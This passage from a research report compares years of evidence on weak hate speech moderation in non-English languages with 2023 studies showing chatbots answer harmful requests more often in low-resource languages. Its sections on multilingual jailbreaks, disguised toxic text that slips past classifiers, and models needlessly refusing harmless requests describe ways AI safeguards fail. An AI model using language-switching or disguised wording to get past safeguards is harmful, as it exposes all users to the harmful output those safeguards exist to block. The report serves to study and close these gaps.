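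English had the highest removal rate (15 of 58 tweets, 95% interval roughly 16% to 38%) and Portuguese the lowest (3 of 32, 3% to 24%), but the samples are too small to establish a gap. A joint test across all eight languages found no significant difference (p = 0.15). The audit is good evidence that Twitter enforced its policy weakly in all eight languages, but it could have missed a moderate difference between them.

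Raw suspension rates can be a misleading measure of how harshly Twitter treated speakers of different languages. Twitter suspended over a quarter of the Arabic accounts in the sample, but it suspended accounts that had posted hate less often than accounts that had not. The Arabic and Turkish samples also contained far more sexual content than the English one, so action against pornographic accounts probably explains many of these suspensions.

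Researchers collected the tweets about ten minutes after they were posted, so the audit missed anything that Twitter removed sooner. Like *HateDay*, it also left out Burmese and Amharic, where earlier investigations had found some of the worst neglect.

### Moderators per language

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms publish moderation reports that include how many human moderators they have for each language. In 2025, Tonneau and co-authors compared six companies' reports in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They averaged the figures published between 2023 and 2024 and, for Twitter (by then called X) and YouTube, estimated how much people posted in each language.

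A raw count is of little use, because a language with more posts needs more moderators. The study therefore compares each language's moderators per post with those for English:

A = (M<sub>l</sub> / V<sub>l</sub>) / (M<sub>en</sub> / V<sub>en</sub>)

Here M is the number of moderators and V is the volume of posts, for language l and for English. A value of 1 means the language has as many moderators per post as English.

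In the full day of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled for their audit, 27.6% were in English and 5.4% in Portuguese. To staff both languages in proportion to their tweets, X would need about 20 Portuguese-speaking moderators for every 100 English-speaking ones (5.4 / 27.6 ≈ 0.20). But Portuguese had only 9% as many moderators per tweet as English, according to the trade publication The Media Leader, which works out at about two for every 100 English-speaking moderators. Arabic and Spanish each had 7% as many per tweet as English. Within Europe, Italian and Bulgarian had about the same number of moderators, although people wrote 78 times as many posts in Italian.

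YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators per post for most European languages than for English, though not for Spanish or Portuguese. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South, which the study defines to include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries whose national language had no moderator, according to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. The equivalent figures were 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found large differences between languages in the EU reports.

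These counts are the strongest evidence that some companies staffed languages unequally, because the law required the companies to report them. They don't show how well the moderators worked, whether they knew the relevant dialects, or how much of the moderation was left to software. The number of posts in a language is an imperfect measure of how many moderators it needs, since one language may have more hateful posts per thousand than another.

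The EU reports are less helpful on accuracy. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that TikTok and two other platforms gave their classification metrics by country, although the European Commission asks for them by language. A fourth platform gave them neither by country nor by language. National figures can hide poor results in a minority language, just as worldwide averages can.

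Tonneau and colleagues used X's staffing figures to simulate how much its moderators could achieve. In the simulation, a classifier ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and moderators read from the top. They each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so each moderator accounts for about 267 decisions a day. The researchers assumed that 31% of the moderators worked on hate speech.

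At X's reported staffing levels, this process prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing most of the engagement took about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic. Arabic has more tweets, and the best available classifier ranks hateful Arabic tweets less well, so moderators must read more harmless tweets to find them.

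Preventing 80% of the engagement would cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue for English, or about $66 million a year, and 7.9% for all eight languages, or about $400 million. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The Arabic result complicates this conclusion, since a better classifier would reduce the number of moderators needed.

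The staffing gaps also do not closely match the removal rates. X had far more moderators per post for English than for Arabic, yet the audit found similar removal rates in the two languages. The staffing figures date from a year after the tweets, when the company had new owners and fewer employees. The mismatch may therefore mean little, but it is still a reason not to treat a shortage of moderators as proof of worse enforcement.

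### Appeals to the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board publishes decisions on individual posts, so outsiders can compare cases by language. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala (2026) coded 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that language shapes procedure but not outcome. Some were summary decisions, in which Meta reversed itself after the Board raised the case. The others followed a full review by a panel of the Board.

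| | Coded as English | Coded as non-English |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 93 | 54 |
| Summary decision | 49% | 28% |
| Full review | 51% | 72% |
| Board overturned Meta after full review | 64% | 73% |

The difference in procedure was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the difference in outcome was not (p = 0.434). The overturn rates cover only 72 cases and correspond to 25 of 39 English cases and 24 of 33 non-English ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about −13 to +30 percentage points, so the Board may have overturned Meta considerably more often in non-English cases, or somewhat less often. "No detectable effect on outcome" would be more accurate than "not outcome".

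The procedural finding has a different weakness. Only 18 of the 93 cases coded as English were known to be in English. The other 75 did not state a language, and Chala assigned them to English by default. Chala argues that this makes any difference between the groups look smaller than it is, because many of the 75 came from countries where English is not the main language. That would be true if the missing labels were unrelated to the procedure. But summary decisions probably contain less text from which to identify a language. If so, they would end up in the English group more often, and the coding could create the difference Chala found.

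Even a clear result would apply only to the cases the Board chose to hear. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and decided 53 cases, according to Lien and Vishwanath. The decisions are good evidence of how the Board handles cases, but they cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes in each language.

### Accounts from users, moderators and researchers

None of these figures shows why moderators make mistakes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. It interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, surveyed 562 frequent social media users, and held focus groups.

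Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that users of all four languages they studied complained of hate speech and inconsistent moderation. Tamil and Quechua speakers worried more about wrongful removal and were more likely to believe that companies wanted to silence them. Some people evaded moderation by changing letters or using emojis. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that nobody moderated Quechua.

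The study also found that companies often had moderators from one country review posts from a whole region, including dialects they did not speak. The leaked documents had described the same problem at Facebook's Arabic review centre in Casablanca. Most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region, but this can make it harder for users to challenge local customs that violate their rights. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues report that its users were more satisfied, but question whether the approach would work on a much larger platform.

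Interviews like these can reveal practices that no company reports, but they cannot show how common those practices are. An account is more credible when users and moderators agree on it. People who agree to take part may have stronger complaints than others, and users who lose a post rarely learn whether a person or a program removed it.

### Would more labelled data close the gap?

Shahid and colleagues argue that a shortage of data only partly explains poor moderation in low-resource languages. Companies and many researchers have treated it as the main reason, which implies that more labelled posts would fix much of the problem. Nicholas and Bhatia also discuss the shortage in their work on language models. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on detecting harmful content or building language tools, mostly in the same four languages as the Center's study. Twelve were academics,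 and four worked or had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

They argue that companies help create the data shortage by withholding users' posts from researchers and spending little on markets that earn them little. They also say that more data would not be enough, because developers designed the standard tools around English.

One interviewee, a researcher in Tanzania, said that people spread hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") in Kenya's 2007–08 election, but with words from a popular song in 2022. Researchers could not obtain posts from either period to study the change. A linguist said that Google had invited Quechua speakers to help with its language tools as volunteers. Several interviewees said that companies hired annotators who lacked the local knowledge to recognise abuse. In India, for instance, "shuttlecock" can be an insult to Muslim women who wear the burka.

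The claim about technology concerns how multilingual models split text into pieces that are common in their training data. This suits English better than Quechua, which builds long words from many meaningful parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (the future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A model that splits the word in the wrong places may not learn what the parts mean. One interviewee reported much better results in Quechua with a tool that splits words according to their grammar. Tamil researchers described a related fault. Software that reduces words to their roots turned the word for "nipples" into "sprout", so a classifier missed sexual harassment.

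These faults are real, but experiments on labelled data do not suggest that they prevent a classifier from working. Turkish and Swahili also build long words from parts, yet classifiers scored about 0.90 on Turkish in Bokaei and colleagues' tests and about the same on Swahili in *AfriHate*. Ordinary multilingual models can therefore do well in such languages when they are trained on enough labelled posts and tested on similar ones. The interviewees' case is stronger for Quechua, which has much less text of any kind.

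More data alone may not close the gap. The gains shrink as a dataset grows, and the *HateDay* results suggest that the groups a dataset covers matter more than its size. English has the most labelled data of any language, yet its best classifier did no better on random tweets than those for Arabic or Indonesian. More data would probably help most if it were recent, covered local targets and dialects, and was labelled by annotators who understood them.

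Collecting such data depends largely on spending, as Facebook's hiring of Burmese reviewers showed. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* (De Gregorio and Stremlau, 2023) more broadly attributes poor moderation in parts of Africa to companies' neglect of markets they consider unprofitable. Interviewees who had worked inside companies agreed. One former Meta employee said the company's safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets.

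This makes the shortage of data partly a result of the companies' priorities, although interviews alone cannot show how large a part those priorities play. The staffing figures support Shahid and colleagues more directly. X had only 7% as many moderators per post for Spanish as for English, and a shortage of data cannot explain that gap because Spanish is one of the seven languages with the most data in Joshi and colleagues' classification.

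## How the 2023 findings compare with what was already known

By October 2023, researchers had spent about five years measuring how much worse hate speech classifiers trained on English performed in other languages, and the Facebook Papers had been public for two years. Three papers on chatbots then reported a similar gap. The older evidence supports some of their claims much better than others.

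### The findings of October 2023

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) found that four widely used language models gave unsafe answers more often in nine other major languages than in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested requests that included no deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards, and found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in languages with less text online.

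| Study | Model | Requests per language | Harmful or unsafe answers, English | Harmful or unsafe answers, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 520 | 1% | High-resource 3%, mid-resource 8%, low-resource 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of four models | 2,800 | 8% | 23% |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT | 315 | 0.6% | High-resource 4%, mid-resource 11%, low-resource 15% |
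| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 315 | 1% | High-resource 4%, mid-resource 4%, low-resource 10% |

The first row gives averages over the four languages in each group. The better-known figure from Yong and colleagues, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It describes the danger from a user who keeps trying different languages, but it is more than twice the average rate for a single language.

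Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Vicuna, an open chatbot, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English requests in one study and 6% in another, which tested a different version. Wang and colleagues used a broad definition of "unsafe" that covered insults, bad ethical advice and questions about everyday physical dangers, which a model can get wrong for lack of knowledge. They also had ChatGPT judge answers after translation into English. When people judged a sample of ChatGPT's answers, they called 2.3% unsafe in English and 8.5% in seven other languages, compared with 2.0% and 10.4% by the automatic method. The gap between English and the other languages was therefore less than fourfold by human judgement, rather than about fivefold.

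In both studies that tested GPT-4 in Bengali, it answered about 13% of the harmful requests, although the requests were different. Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource and Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource, so the group averages depend partly on how each team classified languages.

### Warnings already in print

OpenAI had acknowledged the lack of testing seven months earlier. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had designed, built and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view. Most of the pretraining and safety training text was also in English. OpenAI added that some evidence suggested the safeguards could carry over to other languages, but that they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance".

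OpenAI also wrote in the card that the outside experts who probed GPT-4 before release typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Some tests in several languages had produced text favouring autocratic governments, and OpenAI said more testing was needed to learn whether the choice of language affected the model's output. The card gives no rates of harmful answers by language.

In May 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology published a longer warning, *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), about the language models that companies use to analyse posts, including for hate speech. Nicholas and Bhatia argued that multilingual models "do not and cannot work equally well in all languages", because of a trade-off between languages known as the "curse of multilinguality". They thought a company would probably sacrifice languages whose speakers had less money or political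 power. They also noted that in some languages multilingual models detected hate speech no better than guessing.

They wrote about content analysis but added that many of the same shortcomings applied to models that generate text, so they clearly expected the older problem to reappear in chatbots. They did not test this, and their examples concern misread posts. For instance, the Basque word for "dove" can be an insult, which a model might miss if it has learned the English association with peace.

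Nicholas and Bhatia's commentary that September, *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, came closer to the October findings. It cited a press report that people testing OpenAI's tools had seen a model refuse a request for extremist propaganda in English but fulfil the same request in Farsi. The commentary warned that such a gap could harm all users if someone exploited it.

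### Five claims and a test

The October papers and the discussion around them contain at least five claims. A claim counts as a rediscovery if earlier work had already shown it for safety-trained language models, an extension if the earlier evidence came only from classifiers or platforms, and new if earlier work had shown nothing comparable. Tests and documented cases count as evidence, but warnings do not.

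| Claim | Earlier evidence from classifiers and platforms | Earlier evidence from safety-trained language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built in English weaken elsewhere | Plentiful | One reported case | Extension, close to a rediscovery |
| The weakness follows the amount of data | Mixed | None measured | Extension, true only in part |
| Native-language data and speakers are the remedy | Good | None | Extension, largely untested in 2023 |
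| A model can be able to help with harm in a language without having learned to decline in it | No real counterpart | Shown for coded text | New for ordinary languages |
| The gap endangers everyone, not only the language's speakers | Little | A warning, no test | New, with the harm unmeasured |

### Safeguards built in English weaken elsewhere

This finding has the most support of the five in the older literature. Nozza had shown in 2021 that classifiers trained in English failed at classifying misogyny in Italian, and Multilingual HateCheck had shown large differences in performance across ten languages. Facebook's documents described a lack of classifiers and reviewers for languages including Assamese and Amharic. All of this evidence concerns the moderation of existing text.

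The Farsi case is the nearest precedent involving a model that declines requests. If it happened as reported, someone had seen the fault in the same kind of system before October. But one request in one language could be a fluke, and the public knew of it only second-hand. Yong and colleagues also list earlier attempts to defeat safeguards with mixed languages or coded text. They added a measurement across twelve ordinary languages, with hundreds of requests in each. That is only barely enough for the claim to count as an extension under the test used here.

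Wang and colleagues concluded that English safety training generalises partly to other languages but does not remove the need for training in them. In their tests, ChatGPT gave safe answers to about 84% of the non-English requests. The older experiments had produced a similar result for classifiers. Those trained in one language usually performed better than chance in another, but worse than classifiers trained in that language.

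### The weakness follows the amount of data

Before 2023, research on classifiers gave this claim only partial support. XLM-R did better in languages with more pretraining text, and its later version over-flagged most in Hindi and Arabic. Yet that version scored slightly higher in Mandarin, where it had no labelled posts, than in Spanish, where it had thousands. Meta's study had found that machine translation added more insults in low-resource languages, with exceptions such as Indonesian.

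The 2023 evidence is also more mixed than its main finding suggests. For ordinary requests, Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were clearly more common in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When they simulated users who deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 72% of requests in English and 81% on average in other languages, and GPT-4 to 28% and 41%. In these tests, the amount of data in a language made little difference. They suggest that the attempt to defeat the safeguards outweighed the effect of language on the model's behaviour.

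Figures from Wang and colleagues provide another check. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in ChatGPT's training text, so the table uses the mix for the older GPT-3 as a stand-in.

| Language | Share of GPT-3's training text | Unsafe answers from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.65% | 1.0% |
| French | 1.82% | 13.7% |
| German | 1.47% | 14.7% |
| Spanish | 0.77% | 8.5% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 12.5% |
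| Japanese | About 0.11% | 21.0% |
| Chinese | 0.10% | 8.1% |
| Arabic | 0.03% | 9.2% |
| Hindi | 0.01% | 18.3% |
| Bengali | Under 0.01% | 37.4% |

English was the safest by far and Bengali the least safe, as the claim predicts, but Arabic did better than French with about a sixtieth of the text. Across the nine languages other than English, the rank correlation between less text and more unsafe answers is only about 0.3. Nine languages are too few for a firm conclusion. Each language's share of the safety training may also matter more than its share of all text, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the safety training shares.

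### Sixty-one configurations in 2026

The most thorough later test is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put Deng and colleagues' 315 requests from 2023 to 16 newer models from five companies, in the same ten languages. They ran most of the models at several levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request in each language and configuration, or about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched those of two of the researchers at least 93% of the time.

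For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the language with the most harmful answers.

| Model family | Harmful answers, all languages | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 36 |

The rule that safeguards weaken as a language's data becomes scarcer does not hold for every model. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, two of the languages with the least data. The rule held fairly well for GPT models, which all three of the 2023 papers had tested, but failed for some others.

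The count of 22 calls for some caution, however, because Grok accounts for 16 of the 22, and configurations of the same model are not independent cases. Without Grok, the figure is 6 of 45. The DeepSeek configurations gave so few harmful answers that a handful of requests could determine which language ranked worst.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on about 3,000 requests from Wang and colleagues' dataset, this time with a single answer to each. Again, 22 of the 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The repeat makes it unlikely that a fault in one dataset caused the reversal. It also suggests that the reversal depends on what people ask and is not a fixed trait of a model family.

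Incomprehension could also explain the reversal, because a model that doesn't understand a request in Bengali can't help with it. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of Grok's answers. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than each low-resource language. A simpler explanation may be that Grok's safeguards were already weak in English, so other languages could not weaken them much further. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok's versions without step-by-step reasoning had the lowest general safety of the models tested, but they don't explain the reversal.

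To separate the possible causes, they fitted a statistical model from educational testing, where it serves to check whether an exam question is unfairly hard for one group of pupils:

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub>[(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)])

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the general safety of model j, and δ<sub>jL</sub> is how much safer or less safe it is in language L. β<sub>i</sub> is how hard request i is to handle safely in English, γ<sub>L</sub> is the difficulty language L adds to all requests, and τ<sub>iL</sub> is the extra difficulty of request i in language L. α<sub>i</sub> reflects how well request i separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. With α = 1, θ = 2 and everything else at zero, a model answers safely 88% of the time. If τ rises to 1 for one request in one language, the figure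 falls to 73%.

The values of τ give the data claim some support. After allowing for the general effect of each language, the researchers found that 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Models also gave more varied answers when they received the same request repeatedly in a low-resource language. The 2023 studies mostly relied on one answer per request, so some of their figures for individual languages may be less stable than they appear.

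The study also had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translations from the 2023 dataset. They found problems in 11%, including six severe mistranslations among the requests with the largest language effects. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translation is unlikely to have caused the gap reported in 2023.

Other recent studies also found that data matters but is not decisive. *Minionese* (2026), which covers 18 languages and three open models, reports that safety in all three models dropped sharply between its second and third tiers of language resources, rather than declining gradually as a steady relation would predict. Writing system and the form of the request also affected the results. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), harmful answers were more common overall with American participants using English (27.8%) than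 with Mexican participants using Spanish (22.6%). Claude showed no difference, and one Qwen model did worse in Spanish. Spanish has plenty of data, so this comparison tests the first claim more than the second.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, still finds a persistent gap and names uneven pretraining data as one of several causes. The review selected work on multilingual and low-resource safety, where researchers are more likely to look for gaps and publish them, so the agreement among its studies is weaker evidence than one would expect from 50 studies. The 14-language study of 2026 likewise found that, for classifiers, a language's similarity to the training language mattered more than the size of its dataset.

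### Native-language data and speakers as the remedy

Research on classifiers had produced good evidence for this remedy before 2023. In Nozza's experiment, about 25 Italian tweets closed more than half of the gap, and Facebook had built a Burmese classifier from the decisions of newly hired reviewers. Nicholas and Bhatia recommended that local speakers and experts take part at every step, from collecting data to assessing the finished model.

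The October papers agreed that developers needed multilingual safety work, but the remedies they tested used no data originally written in the target languages. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write safety examples and translate them into nine languages, then trained it on the resulting 500 pairs of requests and replies. Harmful answers to ordinary requests outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. They presented the absence of human annotators as an advantage because annotation is expensive in many languages. Wang and colleagues added a general instruction that made ChatGPT reason in English before answering. This lowered the average rate of unsafe answers in four languages from 16.8% to 9.7%, although the rate in Japanese fell only from 23.7% to 20.3%.

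These results show that developers could remove a large part of the gap without native data, but not that native data is unnecessary, because neither team compared its method with the same amount of native data. SeaLLM-v2, a model with safety training for South-East Asian languages, did better in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the tests by Deng and colleagues. This is one sign that training aimed at particular languages helps, but it does not show whether the training examples had to come from native speakers.

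Hate speech classifiers and language models may need different training data. A classifier has to recognize that an Italian curse is harmless or that an ordinary Hausa word can be an insult, and translated examples don't contain that information. A request for help with a robbery means much the same in any language, so translated examples may be enough to teach a model to decline it. Abuse of a local minority depends more on local knowledge, as hate speech detection does. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 accurately translated requests with unusually large language effects, and the speakers found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution. This result is suggestive, but the sample is small.

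Later evidence is mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a moderation classifier for Singapore that became less accurate when its developers added crudely translated data. They also describe a safety model for nine languages that did better with culturally adapted examples than with translated English ones. In other experiments they describe, translating posts into English before classifying them worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. In a Hindi project, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The quality of the examples evidently matters, whether or not a native speaker wrote them.

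### Able to help, but not trained to decline

When a hate speech classifier fails in Zulu, it gives a wrong label. GPT-4 could fail more dangerously, because it had learned enough of a language in pretraining to write a useful answer to a harmful request but had not learned to refuse in that language. Until a model is fully safety-trained in a language, it therefore becomes more dangerous as it gets better at that language.

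Hate speech classifiers offer only a loose parallel to the 2023 findings. mBERT was pretrained on plenty of Italian text before researchers trained it to detect hate speech using English examples, so its pretraining also covered a language that its training for the task did not. But a classifier can't produce harmful content, so this mismatch led only to wrong labels.

The general idea already existed in language model research. Deng and colleagues credit it to Wei and colleagues, who in 2023 described "mismatched generalization", in which safety training does not carry over to a domain where the model is already capable. Earlier work had demonstrated this with coded text. Yong and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary languages and argued that other researchers had underestimated how well GPT-4 could write in the smaller ones.

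Yong and colleagues' results support the claim, with limits. Averaged over the four low-resource languages, GPT-4 answered 35% of the harmful requests, declined 21% and gave an unclear response to 43%. The unclear responses included nonsense and misunderstandings, so GPT-4's ability in these languages was far from complete. Many of the harmful answers were coherent and relevant, but they were less detailed than those from another jailbreak method. Yong and colleagues say they showed how the safeguards failed but not why. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could confirm that a lack of safety examples was the cause.

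### A danger to everyone

Nearly all the earlier evidence concerned harm near where people spoke the language. When Facebook failed to moderate Burmese, the Rohingya and other people in Myanmar faced the abuse. Someone in Canada had little reason to fear bad moderation in Burmese and little to gain by posting in it.

A chatbot changes this because people can use its answers without speaking the language. Yong and colleagues argued that a lack of training in low-resource languages had mostly inconvenienced speakers of those languages, but now put all users at risk. A month earlier, Nicholas and Bhatia had made the same point in one sentence, with malicious software and election interference as examples. The October papers supported the argument by showing how common the failures were.

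The studies counted answers that engaged with a harmful request. None measured the harm itself, or tested whether the answers were accurate or helped anyone more than an ordinary search engine would. The claim that the language gap endangers everyone is also weaker for some models now, because their safeguards are weakest in English and anyone seeking a harmful answer has no reason to use another language. Those models are just as dangerous to everyone, but the language gap is not the cause.

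### Opposite errors

Classifiers often flagged harmless text. They labelled inoffensive Italian swearing as misogyny, and Arabic posts that condemned hate as hateful. They also commonly missed hateful text, but OpenAI's system card gave the opposite error as its example, the mistaken labelling of text as hateful in other languages or cultures. Nicholas and Bhatia described a similar case from Google, whose researchers found that their classifier flagged an Italian word for bad luck. Two of the three training examples containing the word were hateful, because it forms part of an insult.

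The 2023 papers mainly measured the opposite error, which was how often a model gave a harmful or unsafe answer. None of them measured how often it refused harmless requests in each language, so half of the older problem remained unexamined. A Bengali speaker could have received both more harmful answers and more needless refusals than an English speaker, and these studies would have detected only the harmful answers.

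Their method could even have counted needless refusals as successes, because it would have scored refusing a harmless request the same as refusing to help with a crime. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 requests from 2023, and it rated 45 of them (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless. One came from someone who wanted to protect a credit card from fraud.

Fixing a model's unsafe answers can also make it too cautious. When Deng and colleagues increased the proportion of safety examples in ChatGPT's extra training, its answers became safer but it scored lower on general language tests. They thought the blunt refusals in the training examples might have caused the drop. The tests measured reasoning rather than refusals, so they give only indirect evidence of over-caution. Lowering a hate speech classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off, because it catches more hate speech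 but also flags more harmless posts.

### The case for rediscovery and the case for novelty

Those who call the 2023 results a rediscovery can argue that the older and newer failures had the same cause. mBERT and GPT-4 both learned many languages in pretraining and then learned their task mostly from English examples. Experiments from 2019 onwards repeatedly showed that what models learned in the second stage transferred only partly to other languages. OpenAI's own filter team cited such experiments in 2022, and the company acknowledged in March 2023 that its safeguards for GPT-4 had the same imbalance towards English. Nicholas and Bhatia then wrote that the limits of multilingual models applied to text generation. Anyone who had read these sources could have predicted that GPT-4 would be less safe in some languages than in English, and the experiments needed to check this were inexpensive.

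But the same sources left it unclear whether the models would refuse too much or too little. When Das and colleagues used ChatGPT as a classifier in 2023, it caught 96% of the hateful Hindi cases but wrongly flagged most of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 18% of their Hindi requests, against 1% in English, although a reader might reasonably have expected from the classifier result that it would refuse too much in Hindi. Recognising harmful text when asked about it and declining to produce it seem to be separate abilities, so decades of work on the first would not have revealed a weakness in the second.

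The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because Das and colleagues asked for a yes or no about short hateful sentences, while the later requests covered fourteen kinds of risk, many of them unrelated to hate. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would ask one model to label a set of hateful statements in Hindi and then to write similar ones.

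## Whether citations and researchers carried over into language model safety

The October 2023 papers cite almost no multilingual hate speech research. However, publication records show that several hate speech researchers went on to study language models, some of them starting before October 2023.

### What the October 2023 papers cited

The revised versions of the three papers have 140 references between them. The table's third column counts works mainly about hateful or toxic text, whether on detecting it, filtering it or stopping models from producing it.

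| Paper | References | Hateful or toxic text | Studies of hate speech classifiers across languages | Moderation on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 56 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deng and colleagues | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The ten entries in the third column refer to eight works, because two works appear in two lists each. A looser rule that included general studies of harmful chatbot behaviour would add a few more, but the last two columns would stay at zero.

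Yong and colleagues cite four sources on toxicity or hate speech. They cite Jigsaw's 2020 competition, *RealToxicityPrompts*, and CONAN, a multilingual collection of replies to hate speech, in a single sentence to point out that toxicity and bias benchmarks also concentrate on languages with plenty of data. The fourth source, on provoking toxic replies from chatbots, appears among their references on safety testing.

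Jigsaw's competition most resembles the older transfer experiments, because its training set was in English and its test comments in six other languages. Yong and colleagues cite it only as an example of a benchmark. They also cite *No Language Left Behind* and *SeamlessM4T*, two of Meta's translation projects, to show how many languages translation tools cover. They do not mention that Meta's researchers had measured the insults these systems added to translations.

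Both Deng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite ToxiGen, an English dataset of machine-written statements for training hate speech detectors, and a 2021 study of making language models less toxic. Deng and colleagues also cite OpenAI's paper on its moderation classifier as an example of filtering harmful output. That paper cites the nine-language transfer experiments by Aluru and colleagues, but nothing in Deng and colleagues' text suggests that they followed the reference to this older literature.

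The works that appear in all three lists show more clearly where the authors started. They include two studies from early 2023 of how well ChatGPT performed in many languages, and several papers on safety training and on searching for harmful output. Yong et al. and Deng et al. also cite the idea of mismatched generalisation, in which a model is capable in an area that its safety training does not cover. Even without hate speech research, these works were enough to suggest that a chatbot might answer harmful requests in Zulu or Bengali.

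Both fields did draw on older, general research on multilingual models. Yong and colleagues grouped languages using Joshi and colleagues' classification of languages by available resources. To check whether extra safety training had made ChatGPT less useful, Deng and colleagues used the same 15-language test of sentence pairs that Facebook had used to test XLM-R in 2019.

### Why a missing citation does not prove ignorance

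Wenxuan Wang, the first author of *All Languages Matter*, had worked on content moderation software before writing about chatbots. *MTTM* (February 2023) describes a method for testing whether moderation software still recognises toxic sentences that have been disguised. The method changes letters, words or whole sentences in eleven ways, in English and Chinese. The disguised sentences easily got past two research classifiers and commercial software from Google, Baidu and Huawei. Retraining the research classifiers on such sentences made them much better at detecting them, with no loss of accuracy on the original test.

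The October paper does not cite this work, although its first author plainly knew of it. In the doctoral thesis *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) describes the two projects in consecutive chapters and calls moderation software a safeguard for language models. In both projects, the researchers change the form of a harmful text, keep its meaning, and check whether the safeguard still works. The first project changes the spelling or wording, and the second changes the language.

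Space limits and a preference for recent work also affect what researchers cite. Yong and colleagues published their paper at a workshop and moved their descriptions of other jailbreaks to an appendix for lack of space. Of the 39 references in Deng and colleagues' paper, 33 date from 2022 or 2023, so they would probably have left out a 2021 paper on Italian swearing even if they had read it.

A citation is also weak evidence of influence, as the passing mention of Jigsaw's competition shows. But the reference lists do show that someone who learned of the language gap from these papers would not have learned that classifiers had shown a similar gap for years, or that classifiers often made the opposite error and flagged harmless text.

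### Citations in two later reviews

The link was visible by 2025. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language technology. It describes a large and growing gap between safety research on English and on other languages.

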